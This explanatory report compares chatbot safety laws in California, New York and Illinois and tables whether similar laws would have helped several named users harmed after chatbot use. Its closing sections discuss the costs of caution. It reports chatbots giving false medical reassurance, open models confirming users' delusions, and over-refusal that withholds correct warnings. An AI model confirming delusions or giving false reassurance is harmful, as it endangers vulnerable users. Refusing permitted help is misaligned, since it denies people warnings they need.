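California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, applies to chatbots that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over repeated conversations. Companies must have a procedure to prevent content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and must refer users at risk to crisis services. They must disclose that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. They must also remind users they know are minors to take a break at least every three hours. An injured person can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

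New York's law on AI companions took effect two months earlier, in November 2025. It too requires a procedure for users who express thoughts of suicide or self-harm. Companies must remind adults as well as children at least every three hours that they are not talking to a human. The state attorney general enforces the law, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

Most of the adults in these cases used a chatbot before either law took effect, and several lived in other states. The table shows what similar laws would have required if they had applied to these people and the products they used.

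| User | Place and time | Likely effect of similar laws |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Nelson | California, May 2025 | Little, unless he had mentioned suicide or self-harm |
| Scott Winters | Florida, summer 2025 | Little, because he asked about dizziness |
| Stein-Erik Soelberg | Connecticut, summer 2025 | A crisis referral if he had mentioned suicide, but no duty to challenge his suspicions |
| Jonathan Gavalas | Florida, autumn 2025 | Crisis referrals and reminders, which Google says Gemini gave him |
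| Bowen Wan | Washington State, early 2026 | Reminders that ChatGPT is not human, but no check on her dosing plan |

Whether a general assistant like ChatGPT counts as a companion is also debatable. Both laws exclude some chatbots that companies provide for purposes such as customer service. ChatGPT is mainly a general tool, but Wan described it as a friend.

Rules on medical advice leave a similar gap. California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, forbids AI products from implying that they have a health care license or that a licensed professional is giving the advice. A chatbot can follow this rule and still give dangerous advice. An Illinois law of August 2025 restricts the use of AI to provide therapy, but most of the medical cases here concerned physical illness or drugs. Whether federal medical device rules apply to a product depends largely on what its maker intends it to do,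 so OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT Health is not for diagnosis or treatment may help keep it outside those rules, even if people use it for both.

Political attention has focused on children. Georgetown Law cites a letter from 44 state attorneys general that pressed AI companies about harm to children and teenagers. Age limits and parental alerts would not have applied to Winters, who was 55, or the 60-year-old man who ate bromide.

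### The costs of caution

A chatbot that refuses every question about drugs or symptoms would prevent some of these injuries, but it would also withhold correct warnings. Refusing would have spared Warren Tierney false reassurance about his throat, but it would also have denied the woman in Indonesia the warning about her sudden loss of vision. For a person without a doctor, the alternative may be a search engine or no advice at all. In the trial by Bean and colleagues, people who used a chatbot decided what to do roughly as well as those who used their normal sources, so losing access would not always make decisions worse. Newer models may be more useful, in which case refusing would do more harm.

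Caution can also make a chatbot unpleasant. In tests by Aquilina and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 was safe but tended to dismiss users' feelings more than GPT-5.5 did, although human raters often disagreed about how dismissive replies were. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o, it promised to reduce unnecessary refusals and "overly cautious or preachy responses". It also promised adults more freedom and introduced software that predicts which users are under 18. Adults whom the software mistakes for minors get a more restricted product until they prove their age.

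Scanning everyone's messages for signs of illness, like scanning them for planned attacks, raises mostly false alarms. OpenAI estimated that about 0.01 percent of messages, or 1,000 in every 10 million, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A detector that caught 80 percent of those and wrongly flagged 1 in 500 of the others would catch 800 messages and raise about 20,000 false alarms. That might be acceptable if a more careful model simply answered the flagged messages, but it would be much harder to justify if a stranger read each conversation or the company contacted a relative.

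Users who dislike these safeguards can switch to products with fewer. Anyone with a suitable computer can run an open model without a company monitoring the conversation, which protects privacy but removes a source of help. In the tests by Aquilina and colleagues, the four open models confirmed delusions in 41 to 61 percent of turns. Someone who switched from a guarded chatbot to one of these models could have a delusion confirmed more than eight times as often.
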